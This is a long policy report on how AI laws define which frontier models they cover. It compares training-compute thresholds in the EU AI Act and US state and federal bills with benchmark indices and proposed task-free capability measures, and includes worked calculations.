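# Task-free capability measures as triggers in AI regulation

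## What a legal trigger must do and what makes a measure task-free

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually impose extra duties on a small group of models, called frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, and even their developers cannot predict their full range of abilities. A legal trigger is a condition that, once met, places a model or its developer under these duties. Most triggers rest on a number, and the value at which the trigger takes effect is the threshold. In nearly all current rules, the number is training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations used to train the model, expressed in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

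Training compute measures how much computation went into a model, but critics would rather measure what the model can do. The usual way is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with scored answers. One weakness of benchmarks is that somebody has to choose the tasks. A task-free measure would gauge capability without human-chosen tasks and correct answers. Researchers have devised several, mostly for purposes unrelated to law. Whether one of them could serve as a legal trigger depends first on what a trigger has to do.

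### Who is covered and what they must do

To enforce or obey a rule about a category of product, people need a way to tell which products belong to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, says that when the category is vague, some companies comply with duties they do not have, others break the law without knowing it, and both litigate over scope. A trigger also helps keep a rule proportionate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, treats thresholds as the standard way to match a rule's burden to the risk and to the resources of those who bear it.

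Deciding whom a law covers is separate from deciding what they must do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, divide a legislator's work into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value of the metric to use as the threshold, and which requirements to impose above it. A trigger consists of the metric and its threshold value.

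The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, defines the companies it covers separately from their duties, so Congress could rewrite any duty without changing the definitions. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It is "large" if it also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The corresponding thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company's duties depend on its tier. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model. Large ones must also publish a risk-management framework and undergo a yearly audit, and very large ones must also retain a licensed outside verifier.

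The two decisions vary independently in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and international frameworks and found that their duties had converged while their scope still differed, for instance in the size of model covered. The newest federal bills differ sharply on duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one that would require a licence before release, one that would place government evaluators inside companies, and the revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

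Still, the heavier the duty, the better the trigger has to be. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should lead only to light and reversible duties, such as notifying the government or running further tests, and that more burdensome duties need a measure closer to the risk. A crude measure is good enough if a mistake means that a company fills in a form unnecessarily, but not if it means that the company is barred from releasing its product.

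### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A trigger can fail in two directions. Over-inclusion means covering models that do not warrant the duties, and under-inclusion means missing models that do.

Suppose a legislature wants to cover models that can break into computer networks unaided, and sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Model A took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and is good at translation and little else. Model B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using better methods, and can break into networks. The law wrongly covers A and misses B. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because any threshold low enough to cover B also covers A. To fix both, the law needs a measure that ranks B above A.

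Legislators have mostly kept compute thresholds and added a second condition. The Institute for Law and AI describes two ways that drafts of SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, did this. The May 2024 draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to match such a model's 2024 performance on common benchmarks. The benchmark clause was meant to keep the law from missing strong models once better methods let developers train them with less compute. The final draft dropped that clause and covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP only if their training also cost more than $100 million, to keep the law from covering too many models once computing became cheaper.

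The July FRONTIER Act directed a Commerce Department official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude those whose activities do not. But the same provision allowed the official only to raise the thresholds, which can correct over-inclusion but not under-inclusion. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly openly accepts possible under-inclusion, with a finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

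### Seven tests for a measure

Heim and Koessler compare compute with its rivals on a list of desirable features, and the Institute for Law and AI adds the lawyer's concern with keeping a definition current. Between them they yield seven tests:

1. Does the measure track risk?
2. Can a developer know the value before training, or at least before release?
3. Is it cheap to obtain?
4. Do repeated measurements agree?
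5. Can an outsider check the result?
6. Is it hard to game, that is, to change the score without changing the capability?
7. Can a regulator update it as the technology changes?

Heim and Koessler treat the third and fourth together, as ease of measurement. The two are worth separating because a cheap test can still be unstable. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answers a good deal. Heim and Koessler also favour compute because it rises with the cost of development and so spares small firms. A law can protect small firms with a separate revenue condition, as the FRONTIER Act does, so a measure of capability need not do so.

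The first test causes the most argument. Heim and Koessler call it the most important feature of compute and perhaps the most controversial. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers accept compute thresholds if regulators design them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only together with closer proxies. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis disputes that the model is the right thing to measure, because much of what a modern system can do comes from the software around the model and from the computing power it uses while running. That objection also applies to task-free measures unless they cover the whole system.

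Heim and Koessler count outside checking as a strength of compute, because the cloud companies that rent out the hardware can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it covers rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them. So outsiders can check compute in principle but not yet in practice, and a rival measure should be judged on both.

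How much the second test matters depends on the duty. If a rule requires developers to guard a model against theft during training, its trigger must be a number available before training starts. Developers can estimate compute by then because they plan their training runs in detail, but they can't measure capability until there is a model to test. The Institute for Law and AI notes that a capability trigger could still govern the period between the end of training and release.

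Changing a trigger's number and changing what it measures are separate powers. The final SB 1047 would have let an agency change only the compute figure. Another U.S. bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, defines the systems it covers by compute. It would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could put it into effect. Even where an agency has the power, the usual U.S. process of publishing a proposal and taking comments takes several months to several years. And since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute for Law and AI concludes that an agency with express authority over compute figures might not be able to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough. A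 legislature that wants to allow for a task-free measure would therefore do well to say so in the statute.

No measure does well on every test. Heim and Koessler expect a trade-off between how easy a measure is to take and how closely it tracks risk, with compute at one end and capability evaluations at the other. They rate capability evaluations as more informative about risk than compute, but harder to run, easier to game and harder to verify. A task-free measure would be worth using in law if it tracked risk better than compute does, without giving up as much as benchmarks do on the other tests.

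### The chain of proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something one measures in place of what one cares about. Heim and Koessler describe a chain that starts with compute, in which more compute goes with lower loss (the average error a model makes when it predicts data), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. All of these relationships are imperfect. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and capabilities can appear to jump while loss falls smoothly. The link between capability and risk depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack.

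Each imperfect link in the chain weakens the correlation between compute and risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a correlation of 0.8, with linear relationships and independent errors. Compute then correlates with risk at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A measure of loss would correlate with risk at 0.64, and even a perfect measure of capability would reach only 0.8, because capability itself predicts risk imperfectly.

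A proxy can also become less reliable when a law uses it as a trigger. The Institute for Law and AI warns that stacked proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose, and cites Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Once a score triggers legal duties, a developer has an incentive to lower the score while keeping the capability behind it, because this avoids the cost of those duties. Developers gain nothing from doing this before the law exists. The incentive is unusual in AI, where companies normally want high scores to show to customers.

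A proxy can also become less reliable without anybody gaming it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, as its example of a proxy that went wrong. Heim and Koessler stress that this differs from evasion, because it is ordinary progress when better algorithms let everyone train a given model with less compute. In both cases, the law misses some models it should cover. Regulators can make up for progress by lowering the threshold, although the law then covers more developers. But if developers can change a score at will, no threshold on it will stay safe for long.

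### Degrees of task-freedom

Measures can be task-free to different degrees. The fewer decisions someone must make about what counts as a task and what counts as a right answer before computing a score, the more task-free the measure is.

Capability measures differ in how much they depend on people's choices about what to test, and fixed exams depend on them most. People picked the questions in MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, and marked which answers were correct. Averaging many exams makes each choice matter less but removes none of them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for instance, defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks, and somebody must still decide what goes into the suite. Tests depend less on such choices when people write only a rule for generating problems and a computer produces the problems. Measures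 with no answer key depend on them even less, but still need a body of text or a simulated world to run on. The measure furthest from a fixed exam is a score defined over all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Even this score involves a choice, because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the environments, and nobody can compute the score exactly.

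Measuring training compute requires no tasks either, but compute is an input, so it falls outside the definition. The candidate measures belong to three families.

Measures of option space quantify how many different outcomes a system can bring about. The best known is empowerment, the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about its future states.

Compression-based measures track how few bits a model needs to encode data it has not seen, for example in bits per character of text. They need no answer key because the text itself supplies the correct next character. They measure the "loss" link of the chain, which comes one step before capability.

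Transfer measures assess how well a system handles problems unlike those it has seen before. The main quantity is learning efficiency, or how much new skill the system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge.

The reason for regulating frontier models is also a reason to go further along this scale. If nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, a list of tasks drawn up beforehand will leave out whatever nobody thought of. The Institute for Law and AI considers a definition under which a model would count as frontier until regulators understood it, much as U.S. chemicals law treats any substance missing from an official inventory as new. Such a definition would need either a set procedure for sorting models or a proxy for unknown capabilities, and a task-free measure is a natural candidate for the proxy.

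Legislators, however, mostly fear specific dangers. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 U.S. order that the next administration revoked, named help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and escape from human control. A general score could rise without any of these becoming more likely, or stay flat while one of them did. But testing for the named dangers is also unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to one proposed federal framework, arguing that even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods.

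### Whether any law uses one

No known law or bill uses a task-free measure as its legal trigger. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that compute is the most common basis for defining frontier models, and every regime surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) ties its duties to training compute. Legislators who have added other criteria have chosen money, numbers of users, named dangerous tasks or benchmarks.

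Two legal texts come close to providing for a task-free measure. The EU AI Act provides for the evaluation of "high impact capabilities" with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", and empowers the European Commission to supplement both. The word "indicators" is broad enough that it might cover a task-free score without an amendment to the Act. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from late 2026, would allow a federal body to make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", as quoted by Hashim and colleagues. To enforce such a limit, the regulator would need a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in capability, which a percentage of correct answers on an exam does not provide.

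## Training compute, the trigger now in force

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training text, the model first predicts what comes next, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how changing each parameter would reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the prediction did. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter per token:

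C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

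For models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, N in the formula stands for the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of top speed, 16,000 of them would need about 69 days to train Llama 3.1 405B. A cloud company could check a developer's figure this way.

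The same arithmetic gives a rough cost. At 40% of top speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and 10²⁶ takes about 70 million. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, computing costs $14 million at the European threshold and $140 million at the Californian one, before salaries and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up can afford to reach the European threshold, but few companies can afford to reach California's.

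Deciding which operations to count is harder than adding them up. After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's successful attempts at tasks. They also use existing models to write training text, a form of synthetic data. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, count all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including the generation of synthetic data. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". It gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set criteria for what makes a modification substantial. It doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could arrive at different totals for the same model under the two texts.

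### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law treats training compute as evidence of these capabilities, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model classified this way must evaluate the model, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

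Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it, which can be before training begins. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the classification stands. The threshold therefore creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the regulated party disproves it.

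The Commission can also classify a model that used less compute if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the number of users and the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". Measures of learning efficiency are meant to capture something close to this adaptability, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure it.

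Article 51 also directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies then exceed it. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

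The figure in Article 51 is still 10²⁵. The Commission did not change it in its July 2025 guidelines, but explained how to apply it. Developers may calculate compute from the model's design or from the hardware, provided their estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

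### The American rules and bills

Executive Order 14110 brought compute thresholds into U.S. policy in October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, since a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its general threshold of 10²⁶ reappeared in state law.

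California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a "foundation model" with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a weather-forecasting model would not count however much compute it took. Most of the duties fall on companies whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

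*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test based on training cost. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this with a revenue test like California's, also set at $500 million. The law takes effect in January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which was signed in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

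SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These considerations are close to three of the seven tests for a measure. The legislature would have to make any change.

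The federal proposals mostly start from the same compute threshold. According to FPF, the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, largely adopted the states' definitions. But it set a minimum revenue for every "frontier developer", whereas the states use revenue only to identify the large ones. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, dropped the revenue condition for its lowest tier, which a company enters as soon as it starts training a large enough model.

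The July text requires the Commerce Department to review the thresholds at least every two years. When setting them, the department must consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, as the European Commission must. But it may only raise the thresholds, so it could respond to cheaper hardware but not to better algorithms. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Rep. Trahan's office said the July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the two bills that now compete with it.

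One of these is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A licence is the hardest kind of duty to base on compute alone under Heim and Koessler's rule that heavier duties need better measures. The other is the SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal body hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow and "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so under a limit of this kind the regulator would restrict compute as well as use it to identify which models to watch.

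The AI company Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill, which *Politico* published in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected to the bill's compute threshold, which he put at 10²⁵ operations, and said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The cost estimate above gives his objection some support. A company could cross 10²⁵ for about $14 million, and the price will fall as chips improve, so only a separate condition on revenue or spending would keep small companies out. Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would define covered companies by a combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, revenue, and research and development spending.

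*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft as too rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

### How many models the thresholds cover

Developers of the most advanced models rarely publish their training compute, so public counts are based on estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was one of them.

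*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold that covered a handful of companies when legislators chose it could therefore cover a whole industry within five years. The forecast is uncertain, since the upper figure in each range is about three times the lower.

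Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, covering every model within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The rule would save legislators from guessing how fast compute will grow. But a company would need to know how much compute its largest rival had used, and rivals tend to keep that secret. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures and publishing a new threshold every year.

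### Better algorithms

As algorithms improve, the models just below a fixed compute threshold become more capable. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates the speed of this improvement using over 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, comparing how well the models predicted two standard bodies of text. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though the uncertainty was large, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

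The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months before December 2026. If the eight-month rate had continued, compute needs would have halved three and a half times, and a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train then would now take about 9 × 10²³. Compute needs would have fallen by a factor of 4 at the slow end of the range and by a factor of nearly 50 at the fast end. The study covered text prediction up to 2023, so the rate may differ for today's models and for particular dangerous skills.

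DeepSeek reported that the base version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the base version of Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it ran. Yet DeepSeek had used less than a tenth as much compute to train its model. Article 51 presumes that the Llama model has high-impact capabilities, but not that the DeepSeek model does. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the DeepSeek model would also cover the Llama model.

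Lowering the threshold would restore its coverage but would also bring in many more companies. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $1.3 million, which a small start-up or a university consortium could afford. As algorithms improve, it becomes harder to set a compute threshold that both tracks a given level of capability and exempts small developers.

Defenders of compute answer that regulators mostly need to see new dangers when they first appear. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the AI news publication Transformer, calls these "anticipated" risks, meaning risks from abilities that no model has yet but that some model may soon have. If the largest training runs produce such abilities first, regulators should test the largest models and raise the threshold after each generation that proves harmless. By the time smaller models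 catch up, regulators already know what to expect. Ho and colleagues' results give this argument some support, because they found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. The article leaves open whether thresholds should eventually fall to catch dangerous abilities as they spread to smaller models.

The argument depends on the most capable model also being among those trained with the most compute. Transformer said this had consistently been true of frontier language models, but the pattern has since become less reliable. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier. It explained that OpenAI had got better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another increase in pre-training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to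 larger training runs afterwards, so the drop was probably temporary. But a rule based only on record amounts of compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 as more important than GPT-5.

### Distillation and modified models

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student can gain abilities with far less compute than it took to create them.

DeepSeek tested this in 2025 with R1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. It collected about 800,000 examples, most written by R1 and its predecessors, and fine-tuned several smaller models on them. One was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. After distillation, it solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same base model through a long run of reinforcement learning without a teacher, and that version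 solved 47%.

The extra training took very little compute. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek ran through them twice, the six-operations formula gives about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That adds about a thousandth to the roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP Alibaba had already used for pre-training, yet distillation greatly raised the mathematics score.

Current rules handle distillation awkwardly. The AI Act's recitals would count the computation R1 used to write the examples, but not the much larger amount used to train R1. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes later changes that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", which describes fine-tuning Qwen but not learning from R1's answers. In 2025, New York's legislature tried to close this gap by passing a version of the RAISE Act that also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. To enforce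 such a clause, a regulator has to find out which model was the teacher, which a count of operations doesn't reveal.

Modified models can also lead to over-inclusion. Suppose a company releases the weights of a model it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a small firm fine-tunes the model for a day. The FRONTIER Act's total includes the original run, so the modified model is above the threshold. On one reading, the small firm has trained a frontier model, although it performed almost none of the operations. On another, only the firm's own operations count. The one-third rule in the European guidelines avoids this problem by excluding the small firm. But it would also exclude a modification that used little compute but made a model much more dangerous, for example by removing its training to refuse harmful requests.

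The first-filter argument works fairly well for distillation. A student model usually learns what its teacher can already do, so regulators who tested the teacher will have had some warning about the student's abilities. This helps only if the teacher was under the law's jurisdiction. Regulators also can't assume that the student has the teacher's safeguards, because a student can learn its teacher's skills without its refusals.

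### Computation spent when answering

A model also uses computation each time it answers, about two operations per parameter per token. Developers can improve its answers without changing its training compute, by letting it write out longer reasoning or by having it produce many attempts and choosing the best.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, measured how far extra computation at the time of answering can replace a larger model. They gave a small model this extra computation on mathematics problems and compared it with a model about 14 times its size, holding total computation equal. The small model did better on problems it could sometimes solve without the extra computation, but the larger model did better on the hardest ones. Computation at the time of answering can therefore replace some training compute, but mainly on tasks a model can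 already sometimes do.

One value of training compute therefore corresponds to a range of capabilities. One customer might give a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second to answer, while another runs a thousand copies of it for a week on the same problem. The second customer's system can do more, but the model is below the American threshold in both cases. The Carnegie Endowment's objection that the model is the wrong thing to measure is especially strong here.

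Just after OpenAI released o1, an early model that reasoned at length, Transformer accepted that training compute might miss such systems. It suggested that laws could count the compute used in reinforcement learning or in answering, or add a clause covering models with similar capabilities, as versions of SB 1047 did. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already count reinforcement learning, which is easy to add because the developer does it before release. The compute used in answering depends on the customer and the task, and continues for as long as people use the model. A threshold based on it might catch reasoning models, but it would lose one of the main strengths of training compute, because a model would have no single value and nobody would know the relevant figure before release.

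### Compute as a first filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds think compute measures danger well. Transformer calls it "an imperfect proxy for risk" and says it would be foolish to use compute alone to decide whether a company may release a model. It also considers compute unsuitable for problems such as racial bias or sexual images made without consent, which don't depend on a model's size. It argues instead for a two-stage process in which companies must test models above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the test results determine any restrictions.

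A compute threshold saves money by limiting how many models must be tested. If developers released 500 new models in a year, 20 of them above the threshold, and thorough testing cost $1 million per model, testing them all would cost $500 million, while testing only the 20 would cost $20 million. Most of the saving would go to the companies least able to afford the tests. Transformer therefore argues that replacing compute with direct tests of capability, as some critics want, would hurt start-ups and help the largest companies.

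Another advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts. The number of users and the harm a model has caused become known only after release, too late to prevent the first damage. Later training weakens this advantage a little, because a company that keeps adding reinforcement learning to a released model may cross the threshold during an ordinary update, but the company can still predict that it will.

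Companies might also hide their training runs by spreading them over many sites. Transformer argues that this is unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. This argument is persuasive at 10²⁶ operations but less so at 10²⁵, where the computing may cost a tenth as much.

These are good reasons to prefer compute to a rule that requires every developer to run expensive tests. If there is a cheap way to measure capability, they are weaker, because the cost argument disappears. But that measurement would still come too late for duties that apply during training.

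The two-stage process also corrects only one kind of mistake. If a harmless model is above the compute threshold, the tests will show that it is harmless, and the company will have lost some time and money. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so that mistake can go unnoticed however good the tests are. In the example above, this would apply to any dangerous model among the 480 below the threshold. Algorithmic progress, distillation and longer reasoning all produce mistakes of this second kind.

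How much this matters depends on what a regulator can do about a model below the threshold. In Europe, the Commission can designate such a model once it or the scientific panel notices the danger. SB 53 provides no such power. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the threshold limits even the government's emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk only if it was a frontier model, and a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would not be one.

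## Benchmark suites and capability indices

A law can cover a capable model below the compute threshold if its trigger depends on what the model can do. The usual test is a benchmark suite, a fixed set of benchmarks. A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one number. California's legislature considered a trigger based on benchmark performance in 2024, and researchers advising the European Union have since worked out how to calculate one.

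### California's capability clause

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as models that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as such a model would in 2024. An earlier wording, as summarised by the Senate Judiciary Committee, did not mention a year. Adding 2024 fixed the level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months, so by the end of 2026 the benchmark clause would have covered models trained with roughly 10²⁵ operations.

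The clause would have been hard to apply because the bill named no benchmarks or scores. The model used for comparison also did not exist, since the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). A developer would have had to predict, before training its own model, how it would compare with one that nobody had trained. *Algorithmic Progress* gives an average rate, which is little help in deciding whether the bill covered a particular model.

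SIIA (2024), a software trade association, and nine other groups made the same complaint in a letter to the state senate, writing that the clause's practical meaning was unclear and that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. A regulator could have settled the matter by publishing an equivalent compute figure each year. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that if a federal law contained the same clause, developers could challenge such figures in court unless the law expressly authorised an agency to set them.

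State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, changed the definition mainly in response to fears that the bill would burden small developers and academics. He acknowledged these fears in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) and said he was considering changes. He then told a town hall, as Transformer reported, "We're not looking to cover startups", and announced that a model would also have to cost at least $100 million to train. The June amendment added this condition and removed the capability clause. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that critics had expected the clause to cover smaller and smaller models over time.

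In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the revised bill would grow weaker over time, whereas the earlier draft would have grown stronger. He added that the earlier draft already protected small developers, because a company could claim an exemption if its model was no more capable than one already known to be safe.

A legislature can fix vagueness by naming the tests and the passing score. But any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time, however precisely the law defines it, so a capability trigger needs a revenue or spending condition as much as a compute trigger does.

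### One score from four tests

The EU's AI Act needs a measure of capability because Article 51 attaches extra duties to models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), turns this definition into a formula. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not state the Commission's position.

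The evaluation covered 33 models on four public tests. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge with ten possible answers per question. GPQA-diamond contains hard science questions, some of which take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. The full proposal adds two tests in which a model uses software tools to do longer programming and machine-learning jobs.

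The calculation first puts the tests on a common scale. For each test, it subtracts the average score of all the models from each model's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average on any test.

The next step is a principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many related measurements. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, this sum captures what the tests have in common, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability.

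The averages, spreads and weights are now fixed, so one can combine them into a formula that takes ordinary test scores between 0 and 1:

Index = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P is the score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

Finally, the regulator picks a reference model and uses its index as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose index sets the threshold at 0.99.

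A new model that scores 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 on the four tests has an index of 1.37, so the rule covers it. If its GPQA-diamond score were 0.38 and nothing else changed, its index would be 0.97 and the rule would not cover it.

| Test | Weight | Score, first case | Contribution | Score, second case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
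| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Index | | | 1.37 | | 0.97 |

The second result is so close to the threshold that rounding matters. The printed formula gives 0.98 for GPT-4o's scores, whereas the study calculated 0.99 using unrounded weights. A law that copied the printed formula and threshold would therefore not cover GPT-4o, the reference model, so it would have to give more decimal places.

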